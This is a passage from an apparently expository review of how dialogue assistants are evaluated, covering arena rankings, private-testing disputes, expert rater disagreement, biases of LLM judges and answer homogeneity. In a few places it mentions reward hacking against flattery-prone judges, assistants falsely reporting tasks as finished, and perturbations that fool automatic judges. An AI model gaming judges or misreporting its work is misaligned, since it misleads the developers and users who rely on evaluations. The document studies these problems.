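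Neither measure separates lasting differences in taste from indecision, and neither do the preference shares that reward models learn. The distinction matters because an assistant could learn a user's lasting taste and adapt to it. To tell the two apart, researchers would need the same people to judge many related items, or the same item twice.

The annotators also did not write the prompts. This hardly matters for a request such as "Write a metaphor about time", but an annotator rating a wedding speech would not know if the bride and her brother weren't speaking. Some of the measured disagreement may therefore come from different guesses about what the user wanted.

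### How arena votes become a ranking

Public arenas avoid this problem by letting the person who wrote the prompt judge the replies. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023. A visitor writes a message, reads replies from two unnamed models, and may continue the conversation before voting for the left model, the right model, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

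LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research organisation that then ran the site, explains the scoring. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula from reward modelling but gives a score s to each model rather than to each reply:

P(left wins) = σ(s_left − s_right)

A logistic regression finds the scores that best fit all the votes. The site then rescales them so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of decisive votes, and 10 points to about 51%. Two models that were never compared directly can still be ranked if a chain of comparisons with other models connects them. This assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. That may be false for matters of taste, if voters prefer a warm model to a terse one, a terse one to a funny one, and a funny one to a warm one.

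### Adjusting for length, formatting and tone

Voters may also reward a reply for its length or layout. LMSYS estimated this by adding a term for style:

P(left wins) = σ(s_left − s_right + c · z)

For length, z is the difference between the two replies' token counts divided by their sum, then put on a common scale with the other features. Replies of 500 and 520 tokens therefore count as nearly equal, while replies of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different. LMSYS added similar terms for headers, bold text and lists. Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031.

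After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Arena, the company that grew out of the project, later added emojis and tone to the regression. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick then fell, while the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors ask a model to insult them.

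These regressions don't prove that voters were misled. A longer answer may be better because it explains more, in which case the adjustment removes some real quality along with the padding. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it hoped to run randomised trials. *Style Over Substance* (2025) provides separate evidence that raters can overvalue presentation. It found that raters judged answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy and language separately improved language models' judgments but made no significant difference to crowdworkers' judgments.

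### The dispute over private testing

In April 2025, Meta's experimental Llama 4 entry drew complaints. The operators criticised Meta for not making it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

In the same month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few developers had been testing many versions under false names and publishing only the one they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before the release of Llama 4. Every score includes some luck because it comes from a limited number of votes, so the highest of several scores tends to be too high. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

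Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped. They were roughly ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. At that level of error, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time, so the result was unremarkable. Selecting the highest-scoring entry would still inflate the score, by about 6 points on average with two identical entries and about 22 with 27.

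More votes reduce this error. In Arena's simulation, the inflation was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and new votes after release reduce it further. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and 50 points from 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's operators, argues that these gains depend almost entirely on how much the simulated versions differ in quality, which Singh's team had chosen themselves.

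Arena and its critics disagree partly about what a ranking is for. Arena sees no harm in helping a developer find the version of its model that people really prefer. Singh and colleagues were concerned about unequal access, since they saw no private tests by academic laboratories. Arena answered that it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer could take part. Both sides had something to gain. Several of the critics worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking.

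Arena is probably right that luck accounts for only a small part of a well-tested model's score. But a developer who picks the most popular of 27 versions also picks the one best suited to the people who vote on the site. This is best-of-N selection applied to whole models, and collecting more votes doesn't remove its effect. Singh and colleagues also tested training on arena data. When this data made up 70% of the training mixture, a model's win rate on a set of arena-style prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A language model judged those replies, so it's unclear how far human voters would have agreed.

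According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operators have since tightened their procedures. From September 2025 they marked the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough new votes had arrived. They also began removing votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns and limiting repeated prompts, which excluded around 10% of votes.

### Arenas in 2026

Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached annualised revenue of $100 million. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). The service is aimed partly at model developers, so Arena has a commercial interest in companies whose models it ranks. Arena has also added a ranking for faults that voters could easily miss, such as taking unrequested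 actions or falsely reporting that a task is finished.

Absolute ratings of a model can fall over time even when the model stays the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that did not change during that time. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

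A simple model explains how both can be true. A voter rejects both replies when the better one falls below some threshold of quality, and otherwise picks the better one. If the threshold rises as people get used to better assistants, they will reject more pairs without changing their minds about which reply is better. Rejections increased among returning voters, whom Chen and colleagues tracked by an identifier derived from their network address. People who started voting later were also stricter from their first recorded vote.

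The increase remained when Chen and colleagues controlled for language, topic and difficulty labels, and it also appeared on easy English prompts. This is evidence against harder prompts as the cause, although the data did not include the prompts' text. A score of 4 out of 5 from 2023 may therefore mean something different from a 4 given a year later. Asking raters to choose the better of two replies avoids most of this drift, but it doesn't show whether either reply was good enough.

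### Psychiatrists with a shared rubric

Experts might agree with each other more than crowdworkers do, especially when they have written standards. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three psychiatrists and 360 replies from four language models. The replies answered invented messages about conditions such as depression, psychosis and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). After a 90-minute joint practice session, the psychiatrists separately scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, using a written description of each score.

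Agreement was poor on all eight, with intraclass correlations ranging from 0.087 to 0.295. Values under 0.40 usually count as poor. The intraclass correlation estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies, rather than from the raters or error.

The lowest value was for boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply conveyed the limits of an AI system. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Psychiatrist A gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, C said a reply deserved a high mark only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's standard.

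The psychiatrists' general outlooks also differed. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt the user. B worried that a safe but cold reply would drive someone away before they sought help, and C put most weight on the user's culture and circumstances. They disagreed only slightly more about replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about replies on ADHD, by 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

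The low correlations partly reflect the design. A rater who gives almost every reply a 2 tells us little about which replies are better, and correlations also fall when the replies are similar in quality. The psychiatrists didn't compare replies directly, and they might have agreed more often if asked to choose the better of two. But comparisons could have hidden C's objection, since C might choose one reply while considering both inadequate. The study shows that experts can disagree this much, but it can't show how common that is because it had only three raters, all trained in the United States.

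Other clinicians have agreed more closely when answering narrower questions. *VERA-MH* (2026) reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 among clinicians who rated the safety of simulated conversations, after its developers had cut the number of questions and arranged the rest as a flow chart. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), agreement between two experts on 60 replies was 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing, but 0.40 for endorsement, the quality closest to sycophancy. These studies used different statistics and materials, so their figures are only loosely comparable. They suggest that experts can apply a precise rule consistently, but agreement on a rule doesn't show that it is the right one. If a rubric adopted C's rule on boundaries, raters could agree perfectly and A would still think the rule too strict.

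### Single replies and whole conversations

A rating of one reply also leaves out what happens next. A psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study pointed out that telling someone they are doing fine may comfort them now but delay treatment for years. Rating the reassuring answer at turn 20 of the wedding conversation raises the same problem.

Longer test conversations solve only part of this problem. For Meena, crowdworkers chatted for 14 to 28 turns, but they still judged each reply separately, and the score was the percentage of good replies. A reply that ruined the conversation would therefore lower the score no more than a clumsy remark would.

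Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, runs an arena where users compare models' replies during ongoing conversations. Its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* explains that the interface encourages users to continue with the model they preferred, and that a single conversation may include several comparisons. This brings the votes closer to ordinary use. But the model can change partway through, so a user may judge one model's reply in a conversation where another model wrote the earlier replies.

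## Automatic judges of open-ended dialogue

A developer that revises its assistant every few weeks can't ask 25 people to rate every reply, so programs do most of the scoring in research and in training.

### Word overlap with a reference reply

BLEU, the best known of the older similarity measures, calculates the share of a reply's word sequences that also occur in a reference reply written by a person. It does this separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the result if the reply is shorter than the reference.

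*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) includes an example that shows why scoring replies by their word overlap with a reference fails for dialogue. One speaker suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active", and a model's reply is "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Both are reasonable, but they have no words in common, so the model's reply scores 0. If a model instead copied the reference but changed "hate" to "love", the reply would make no sense but would score 0.66, because 8 of its 9 words, 6 of 8 pairs, 4 of 7 triples and 3 of 6 four-word sequences would match.

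Liu and colleagues compared such scores with human ratings. On casual Twitter conversations, the rank correlation was 0.36 for the best version of BLEU and 0.12 for ROUGE, a measure from summarisation. On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, no correlation differed significantly from zero. Ratings from two random halves of the human raters correlated at about 0.95, so noise in the ratings does not explain these results.

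Averaging over many replies didn't solve the problem. In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017), overlap measures could not rank even four sources of replies (three programs and a group of people) in the same order as human raters. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) reports a correlation of −0.88 between BLEU and human evaluation, so the systems people liked more tended to overlap less with the reference.

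### How a model judge works

The usual judge today is a general-purpose language model that follows a written prompt. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example. The model must judge two conversations impartially on criteria that include helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity, and must ignore their order, their length and the assistants' names. It must first write a short explanation, so that the verdict can draw on the reasons, and then end with a fixed code for A or B, which a script can read.

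A judge can also score one reply at a time, for instance from 1 to 5. The script can either take the number that the model writes or use the probability P(v) that the model gives to each possible number v:

score = Σ v · P(v)

If the model assigns a probability of 30% to a score of 3, 60% to a 4 and 10% to a 5, it will most likely write 4, but the average weighted by these probabilities is 3.8. The weighted score can therefore distinguish between two replies that would both receive a 4.

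Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, compared the written and weighted scores using GPT-4o. On casual conversations, the written score followed human ratings slightly better, with a Kendall's τ of 0.56 against 0.53 (1 means identical order). They then tried to fool the judge by altering replies, such as by adding a speaker label like "teacher:" to the front of a person's reply, scrambling its words or repeating the previous message. Speaker labels fooled the judge 27% of the time with the written score and 3% of the time with the weighted score.

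An automatic judge can agree with human ratings and still be easy to fool. On a second set of conversations, a judge based on GPT-3.5 and an older program called UniEval correlated almost equally well with human ratings, at 0.47 and 0.49. But replies that repeated the context fooled the GPT-3.5 judge 40% of the time and UniEval 4% of the time.

The order of the replies also affects the verdict. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 tended to choose the first reply and ChatGPT the second. The standard remedy is to run every comparison twice, swapping the order the second time. Saito and colleagues counted contradictory verdicts as a draw, while Li and colleagues averaged the two results.

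Swapping the order of the replies stops a judge's preference for one position from favouring one assistant, but it doesn't make the judge compare the replies' quality. A judge that always picks the first reply will be right in exactly one of the two orders, giving it an accuracy of 50%. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, found two small open models that picked the first conversation around 90% of the time. One of them, Phi-4-Multimodal, had an accuracy of 50.0%.

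### Length, vagueness and flattery

Length was one of the first biases that researchers measured. In 2023, Saito and colleagues collected 100 replies to each of three creative prompts, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii, and had GPT-4 compare pairs of them. When one reply was much longer, GPT-4 almost always chose it. Since the longer replies may have been better, they also tested GPT-4 on conversations from HH-RLHF that a person had already compared. They defined verbosity bias as

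P(judge disagrees | person chose the shorter) − P(judge disagrees | person chose the longer)

The result was 0.33 for GPT-4 and 0.43 for GPT-3.5. However, each pair had only one human label. If longer replies are usually better in this dataset and some labels are mistakes, even an excellent judge would disagree more often with the labels that favour shorter replies.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, avoided this problem by changing one feature at a time. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate its length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, then rewrote the exaggerated version back into a plain one. Both answers had been rewritten, so general traces of rewriting could not explain a preference between them. Three people judged each of the 100 pairs for each feature.

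They calculated how often a model chose the exaggerated answer, which they call skew, and how often its choice differed from the human majority's, or miscalibration. A judge can have the same skew as people and still be badly miscalibrated. For example, the judge and the human majority could each choose the exaggerated answer half the time but disagree on every pair.

Across all five features, models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Reward models did worse than a coin toss on vagueness and jargon. The tested models also chose the answer with a list 89.5% of the time, but people usually preferred the list too, so the reward models' miscalibration there was only about 15%.

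Flattery produced one of the largest differences between language model judges and people. The models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. Reward models chose it about as often as people did. The questions contained opinions, such as the view that modern art is lazy, so the result is better evidence about praise and agreement on matters of taste than about false claims.

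Some of these preferences may come from the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train all four of their reward models. People chose the reply with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had one, and the reply with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it. The reward models seem to have exaggerated these tendencies. On the edited pairs, the features had an average correlation of 0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Miscalibration fell only from 39.4% to 32.5% after the researchers added training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature loses.

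### Faults that judges miss

A judge can also miss faults in a conversation. *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2025) tested this in English, Chinese, German, French, Portuguese and Spanish. Simulated users with varied backgrounds and moods held about 36,000 conversations of up to ten turns with eight open chatbots. GPT-4.1 labelled eight kinds of fault in them, and the researchers used these labels to pick 100 conversations per language with a balanced mix of faults. Human annotators then marked each fault as present or absent and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5.

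Six language models did the same task as the annotators, with the same instructions. GPT-4.1 had the highest rank correlation with people's overall ratings, at 0.47. All six models were good at recognising conversations without a given fault, but even the best had F1 scores below 0.4 for detecting lack of empathy, failures of common sense and irrelevant replies.

F1 combines the share of real faults that a judge finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Suppose 10 of 100 conversations lack empathy, and the judge flags only one conversation, correctly. It classifies 91 of the 100 correctly, and its F1 for fault-free conversations is 0.95, but its F1 for faulty ones is only 0.18. The weakest judges in the study had roughly this profile on empathy and common sense, so a high overall accuracy would have hidden the faults they missed.

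In one conversation, a user asked for recent data on religious trends, and the chatbot responded by asking whether she had seen any figures. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the chatbot 5 out of 5 and praised it for addressing her questions. A human annotator gave it 3.5 because it had not answered her.

The test's annotators agreed only moderately about empathy (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.39 and 0.54), although they matched each other's fault labels much better than the models did. Because GPT-4.1 helped choose the conversations, faults it can detect are over-represented, which probably raises its score. All six judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

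A judge's scores for different qualities may not be separate measurements. *The Oracle Has Spoken* (Chen, Babkin and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to score replies for turn-taking, recognition of the user's intent, rhetorical structure and handling of references such as pronouns. The four scores correlated with each other at 0.90 to 0.99. GPT-4 gave all four in one answer, so a general impression of the reply may have influenced them all. But scores from another judge, Themis, correlated at 0.83 to 0.93 even though it scored its four criteria one at a time. The replies came from models before and after fine-tuning, so the qualities may really have improved together. It would still be risky to conclude from such scores that an assistant is good at turn-taking but poor at recognising intent.

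### Replies that divide human raters

Jiang and colleagues found that automatic scores tracked the average human rating less well when replies were similar in quality or when raters disagreed strongly. This held for all three kinds of score they compared with their 25 human ratings per reply: measures from 56 language models of how predictable each reply was, scores from 6 reward models, and ratings from 4 model judges.

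Part of this drop follows from how the replies were selected. If 25 ratings of a reply have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, their average has a standard error of 0.24. Two replies whose averages differ by 0.2 may therefore be equally good, in which case the difference is due to chance and no judge could predict which reply would score higher.

Training on these scores can still do harm. Jiang and colleagues point out that reward models give different scores to replies that people like equally. If training scales the scores by β = 10, a spurious gap of 0.3 between two such replies multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by e³, or about 20.

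### From single turns to whole conversations

Most of these tests cover one reply or a short chat. UPHELD, a benchmark that Subasic and colleagues built from professionally scripted dialogues, tests every turn of a longer exchange. The dialogues include tutoring, customer service and advice on choosing a major. At each turn, a model sees the conversation so far and writes the next message. Five people compare it with the scriptwriter's message, rating similarity of content from 1 to 5 and similarity of style on a three-level scale. They also judge whether the model's message is a reasonable continuation.

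UPHELD mainly measures how closely a model follows a human script. Model judges' ratings of content similarity correlated with people's ratings at 0.23 to 0.40, depending on the prompt. A simpler method, which converts both messages into vectors and measures the angle between them, reached 0.58, though detecting similarity better doesn't necessarily make it a better judge of conversation. No single automatic measure correlated above 0.17 with people's judgments of whether a reply was reasonable. People accepted most replies from every real model, which left little variation to predict.

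A random forest that combined all the automatic scores reached a correlation of 0.63 for content on UPHELD, but only 0.23 on conversations from a chatbot arena and 0.32 on another set of human dialogues. A support vector machine that combined the same scores had a lower correlation on UPHELD, at 0.55, but much higher correlations on the other two sets, at 0.49 and 0.54.

Subasic and colleagues argue that a scripted reference makes sense for their dialogues, even though many replies could be acceptable, because asking how to make a Caesar salad allows fewer good answers than asking who makes the best one. They had GPT-4o write two continuations at each of 100 points in UPHELD and judge whether the contents were similar. It judged them similar in 93% of cases, compared with 74% for open-ended questions. This is weak evidence, because the fact that one model tends to repeat itself doesn't show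 that people would all say the same thing.

The model judges also matched human labels better when the annotators agreed with each other. On a five-point scale, agreement with the most common human label was 0.63 when all five annotators gave the same label, and 0.34 when only two did.

UPHELD still scores each message against a fixed history, whereas Züfle and colleagues tested judges on whole conversations. They used recordings of 1,636 pairs of strangers who had talked for at least 25 minutes and then rated the conversation. The judges, open models with up to 30 billion parameters, scored each conversation from 0 to 10. The best correlation with the participants' ratings was 0.32. Judges could tell a very successful conversation from a very unsuccessful one with up to 94% accuracy, but choosing the longer transcript achieved 83%. On more ordinary pairs of conversations, the judges stayed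 below 70%, and choosing the longer transcript achieved 61%.

The researchers then tested the judges on 200 phone-style conversations about flight bookings, most of them with AI systems. The shorter conversation was usually better, so length can be a sign of trouble in a booking, even though it can be a sign of enjoyment in a conversation between strangers. A rule that always picked the shorter conversation agreed with people 65% of the time on which agent had done the task better. Most judges did no better than this rule, while people agreed with each other 84% of the time.

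Züfle and colleagues also put different judges on the same scale by fitting a straight line from each judge's scores to human scores on 32 reference conversations. This makes an average of 7 from one judge comparable with a 7 from another. It doesn't change the order of the conversations, so a judge that ranks them badly will still rank them badly.

### Contrasts across several turns

Li and colleagues blame part of the difficulty on the data used to train reward models. Most preference datasets contain single replies, or pairs of conversations that are identical until the final turn, so a mistake in the shared history provides no training signal. If both versions of the wedding conversation have the same forgetful reply at turn 12, comparing them at turn 20 won't train the reward model to penalise it.

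Their method, MUSIC, creates pairs of conversations that differ at several turns. It takes the opening turns of an existing conversation and continues them in two branches, with Gemini 1.5 Pro playing both the user and the assistant. In the better branch, the assistant answers normally. In the worse branch, it follows a hidden prompt to invent a related but different request and answer that one well. The invented request is then removed from the transcript. For example, if the man asks for a warmer speech, he might receive a well-written shorter one. After up to five such turns, the better branch becomes the preferred example and the worse branch the rejected one.

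Li and colleagues added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model with 9 billion parameters. They used it to choose the best of two, four or eight replies at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the resulting conversations better than those chosen using a reward model trained without the extra pairs, and the advantage generally grew with the number of candidates. On RewardBench, a mostly single-turn test, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.2%. Most of the gain came from reasoning tasks, and accuracy on ordinary chat barely changed.

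The gain doesn't prove that the reward model had learned to follow a conversation. In the worse branch, nearly every reply fails to address the request just before it, so a reward model could detect the problem one turn at a time, without detecting, for example, that turn 15 contradicts turn 3.

### Training and testing with the same judge

The same model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, created MUSIC's training pairs, simulated the user in the test and chose the winner. If its judgments have an unusual bias, the reward model may have learned that bias and then scored well because of it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest tests with human judgments.

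The risk is greater when a developer trains an assistant against one judge and measures its progress with a related one. If both judges favour flattering replies, reward hacking will look like an improvement. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that models and evaluators can adapt to each other in this way while results on independent criteria stall or decline.

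Using another company's model as the second judge may not be enough. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, judges from three companies, as a group, chose flattery far more often than people did. Judges also tend to prefer text they wrote themselves. Saito and colleagues note that this preference matters mainly when the replies being compared come from different models, because in training the same model usually writes both replies. A better check is a set of human ratings that the developer never uses for training.

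### Cost, repeatability and agreement with people

Developers accept these risks because automatic judges are cheap and fast. In 2023, Saito and colleagues paid about $0.05 per automatic judgment and put the cost of a human judgment at $0.75. Automatic judges are also easier to hold constant, since a developer can run the same version of a model with the same prompt months later, whereas arena voters became stricter over time.

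Recent judges can also agree closely with people on well-defined questions. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue, used Claude Opus 5 to answer questions such as whether a reluctant speaker had granted a request. The model agreed with the majority of human experts 89.3% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 77–88% of the time. In *ConvoDrift* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash detected changes of tone with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.89. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) found that GPT-5's pass-or-fail verdicts matched human verdicts about as well as people's verdicts matched each other, though the comparison covered only 37 conversations.

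Automatic judges often agree less with people on broader questions. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), where assistants discuss programming tasks with a simulated user, agreement was 0.70 for naturalness but 0.51 for coherence across the whole dialogue. However, in *MultiTalk* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with several participants, one judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.84 or more on every group of criteria. *MultiTalk* recommends such judges as a repeatable substitute for human evaluation during development.

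Even a mediocre judge of single conversations can rank assistants correctly. The coherence judge in *Dialogue SWE-Bench* agreed with people on 84.3% of the pairs of systems that people had rated significantly differently. If people prefer assistant A to assistant B in 60% of conversations, and a judge agrees with them 70% of the time and errs at random otherwise, it will choose A in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of conversations. Over 1,000 conversations the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the judge will probably rank A first. But if B's replies are longer and the judge favours length, its errors will favour B, and adding conversations will only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

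If researchers have compared a judge's scores with human ratings on the same question and similar conversations, the scores are therefore good evidence of what people would say, but much weaker evidence about anything else. *ToolTurns* (2026), a test in which assistants use software tools over several turns, found that scores for dialogue quality ranked models differently from task completion, with a correlation of 0.23.

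In the wedding conversation, a judge could check whether the reply at turn 20 takes account of the quarrel, but not whether the man should tell his brother to stay away, because nobody in the conversation has asked his sister what she wants.

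## Repeated sampling: how similar the answers to one prompt are

To test whether an assistant gives everyone nearly the same answer, researchers send one open-ended prompt to a model many times, in separate conversations, and measure how similar the answers are. Scoring replies one at a time can't detect this repetition. If fifty people ask for a wedding speech, for example, each may get a good one, but several of the speeches might open with the same joke.

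The answers can differ because the model draws each token at random, according to the probabilities it computes. Researchers can adjust the draw by raising the temperature, which makes the probabilities more equal. They can also set top-p, and a value of 0.9 restricts the draw to the most likely tokens that together account for 90% of the probability.

Reports of mode collapse in trained assistants go back to at least 2022, when the pseudonymous writer Janus described it, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *Verbalized Sampling*. In *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, Mohammadi (2024) had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and the chat version trained from it each continue the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The base model's continuations varied widely, while the chat model's fell into a few tight groups. When Mohammadi altered the text partway through to push the chat model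 off course, it returned to its usual account. Mohammadi attributed the difference to RLHF, but the chat model had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Two wedding speeches almost never match word for word, so researchers compare their meanings with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a separate model computes from a text. That model's training gives texts with related meanings vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors u and v agree:

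cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

For the vectors (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2), the products of matching entries add up to 8 and each vector has length 3, so the cosine similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated texts usually score close to 0. Fifty answers form 1,225 pairs, and researchers typically report the average similarity across all pairs.

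### Fifty answers to each of a hundred prompts

Jiang and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind on requests from real users. They sorted about 100 requests by hand to build a taxonomy of 6 categories and 17 subcategories, then had GPT-4o label all 26,070 requests, allowing several labels for each. Creative writing was the most common label, at 58.0%. Explanations of concepts, help with learning a skill and hypothetical scenarios each made up between 22% and 24% of requests, and brainstorming made up 15.2%. GPT-4o also proposed 314 types of request that were not in the taxonomy.

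The study used 100 prompts from this collection that people had confirmed were open-ended. It sampled 50 answers to each prompt from each of 25 models, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. The average similarity between a model's answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 for 79% of model-prompt pairs. Answers to different prompts had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2.

Answers from different models were also similar, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success, although the two models are closely related.

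Jiang and colleagues then pooled all 1,250 answers to each prompt and picked out the 50 most alike. On average, these 50 came from about eight models; if every model had its own way of answering, they would all have come from one. Switching to another company's assistant may therefore bring less variety than a user expects.

### How similar are different ideas?

Comparing with unrelated prompts is a weak test, because two answers to the same prompt share a language, a subject and often a length, even if they have nothing else in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how similar answers to the same prompt are when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They used answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them from 43 of the original models.

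For 50 prompts, an algorithm separated the ideas by grouping the answers' embeddings, and 32% of pairs from different groups had a similarity above 0.8. For 15 prompts, a language model sorted the answers by core idea using only their text, and 20% of pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. A similarity of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers express the same idea.

Some of the original effect remains under this stricter comparison. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, which is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The remaining effect could be larger than these ratios suggest, because language models also wrote the different-idea pairs, and any writing style that models share would make those pairs more similar too.

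Very different sets of answers can also have the same average similarity. Suppose the similarity is 0.85 between two answers with the same idea and 0.70 between two with different ideas. If 40 of 50 answers share one idea and the other ten each have a different one, the average over all pairs is about 0.80. Fifty loose rewordings of a single idea could produce the same average.

Jiang and colleagues' main example was a request for a metaphor about time. They wrote that the answers "form just two primary clusters", one about a river and one about a weaver. To measure how common each metaphor was, Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models and had a language model list what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%. In 2,150 of the original study's answers, a river appeared in 90.2% and a weaver in 3.3%.

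This refutes the description of two clusters, but the answers still varied little, since 80–90% of them used the same image. Some of the less common images came from answers that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 new answers that settled on one, 85.1% used the river. However, the topic of time was unusually likely to produce similar answers. On most measures of variety, it was among the three least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

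Neither study shows how often people would choose the river. The comparison goes back to Heraclitus, so models may have learned a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts but gave up because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions. They also found no clear way to interpret the figure of eight models in the top 50. If it were impossible to tell which model wrote an answer, the expected number would be about 22, so eight lies between complete separation and complete mixing of the models' answers.

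The current version of Jiang and colleagues' paper is worded more cautiously than the text the critics quote. It describes "two visually prominent regions" in a two-dimensional projection of the embeddings and presents the similarity of unrelated answers as a guide to interpreting the similarity scale, not as a matched baseline.

Comparing one-word answers avoids the problems of embeddings. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) gave each model 31 prompts, such as "Name a tree", four times each and counted exact matches. Oak made up 94% of the trees named, and "serendipity" made up 41% of the answers to "Pick a word". This study has no human baseline either. People might well name oaks often, but it seems unlikely that 41% would pick "serendipity".

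How similar the answers are also depends on the requested format. When Parikh asked for the word in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, "serendipity" rose to 64% of answers and the number of distinct words fell from 52 to 36. Across all the prompts, XML had a similar effect, two other data formats had no reliable effect, and plain square brackets made answers slightly more varied. An application that requests JSON may therefore receive more uniform suggestions than someone chatting with the same model.

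### Sampling settings and the wording of the prompt

A different sampling method might produce more varied answers if the model already gives other answers some probability. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction (here 0.1) of the most likely token's, and raised the temperature to 2.0. Fewer pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.9, but 81% still exceeded 0.7.

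The earlier version of their paper concluded that solutions were needed "at the model training level". Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method is little evidence about others. They add that min-p was a poor test, because human ratings its own developers collected show no gain in variety over ordinary sampling. The current version of the original paper calls training "another crucial component" and also treats sampling methods as important.

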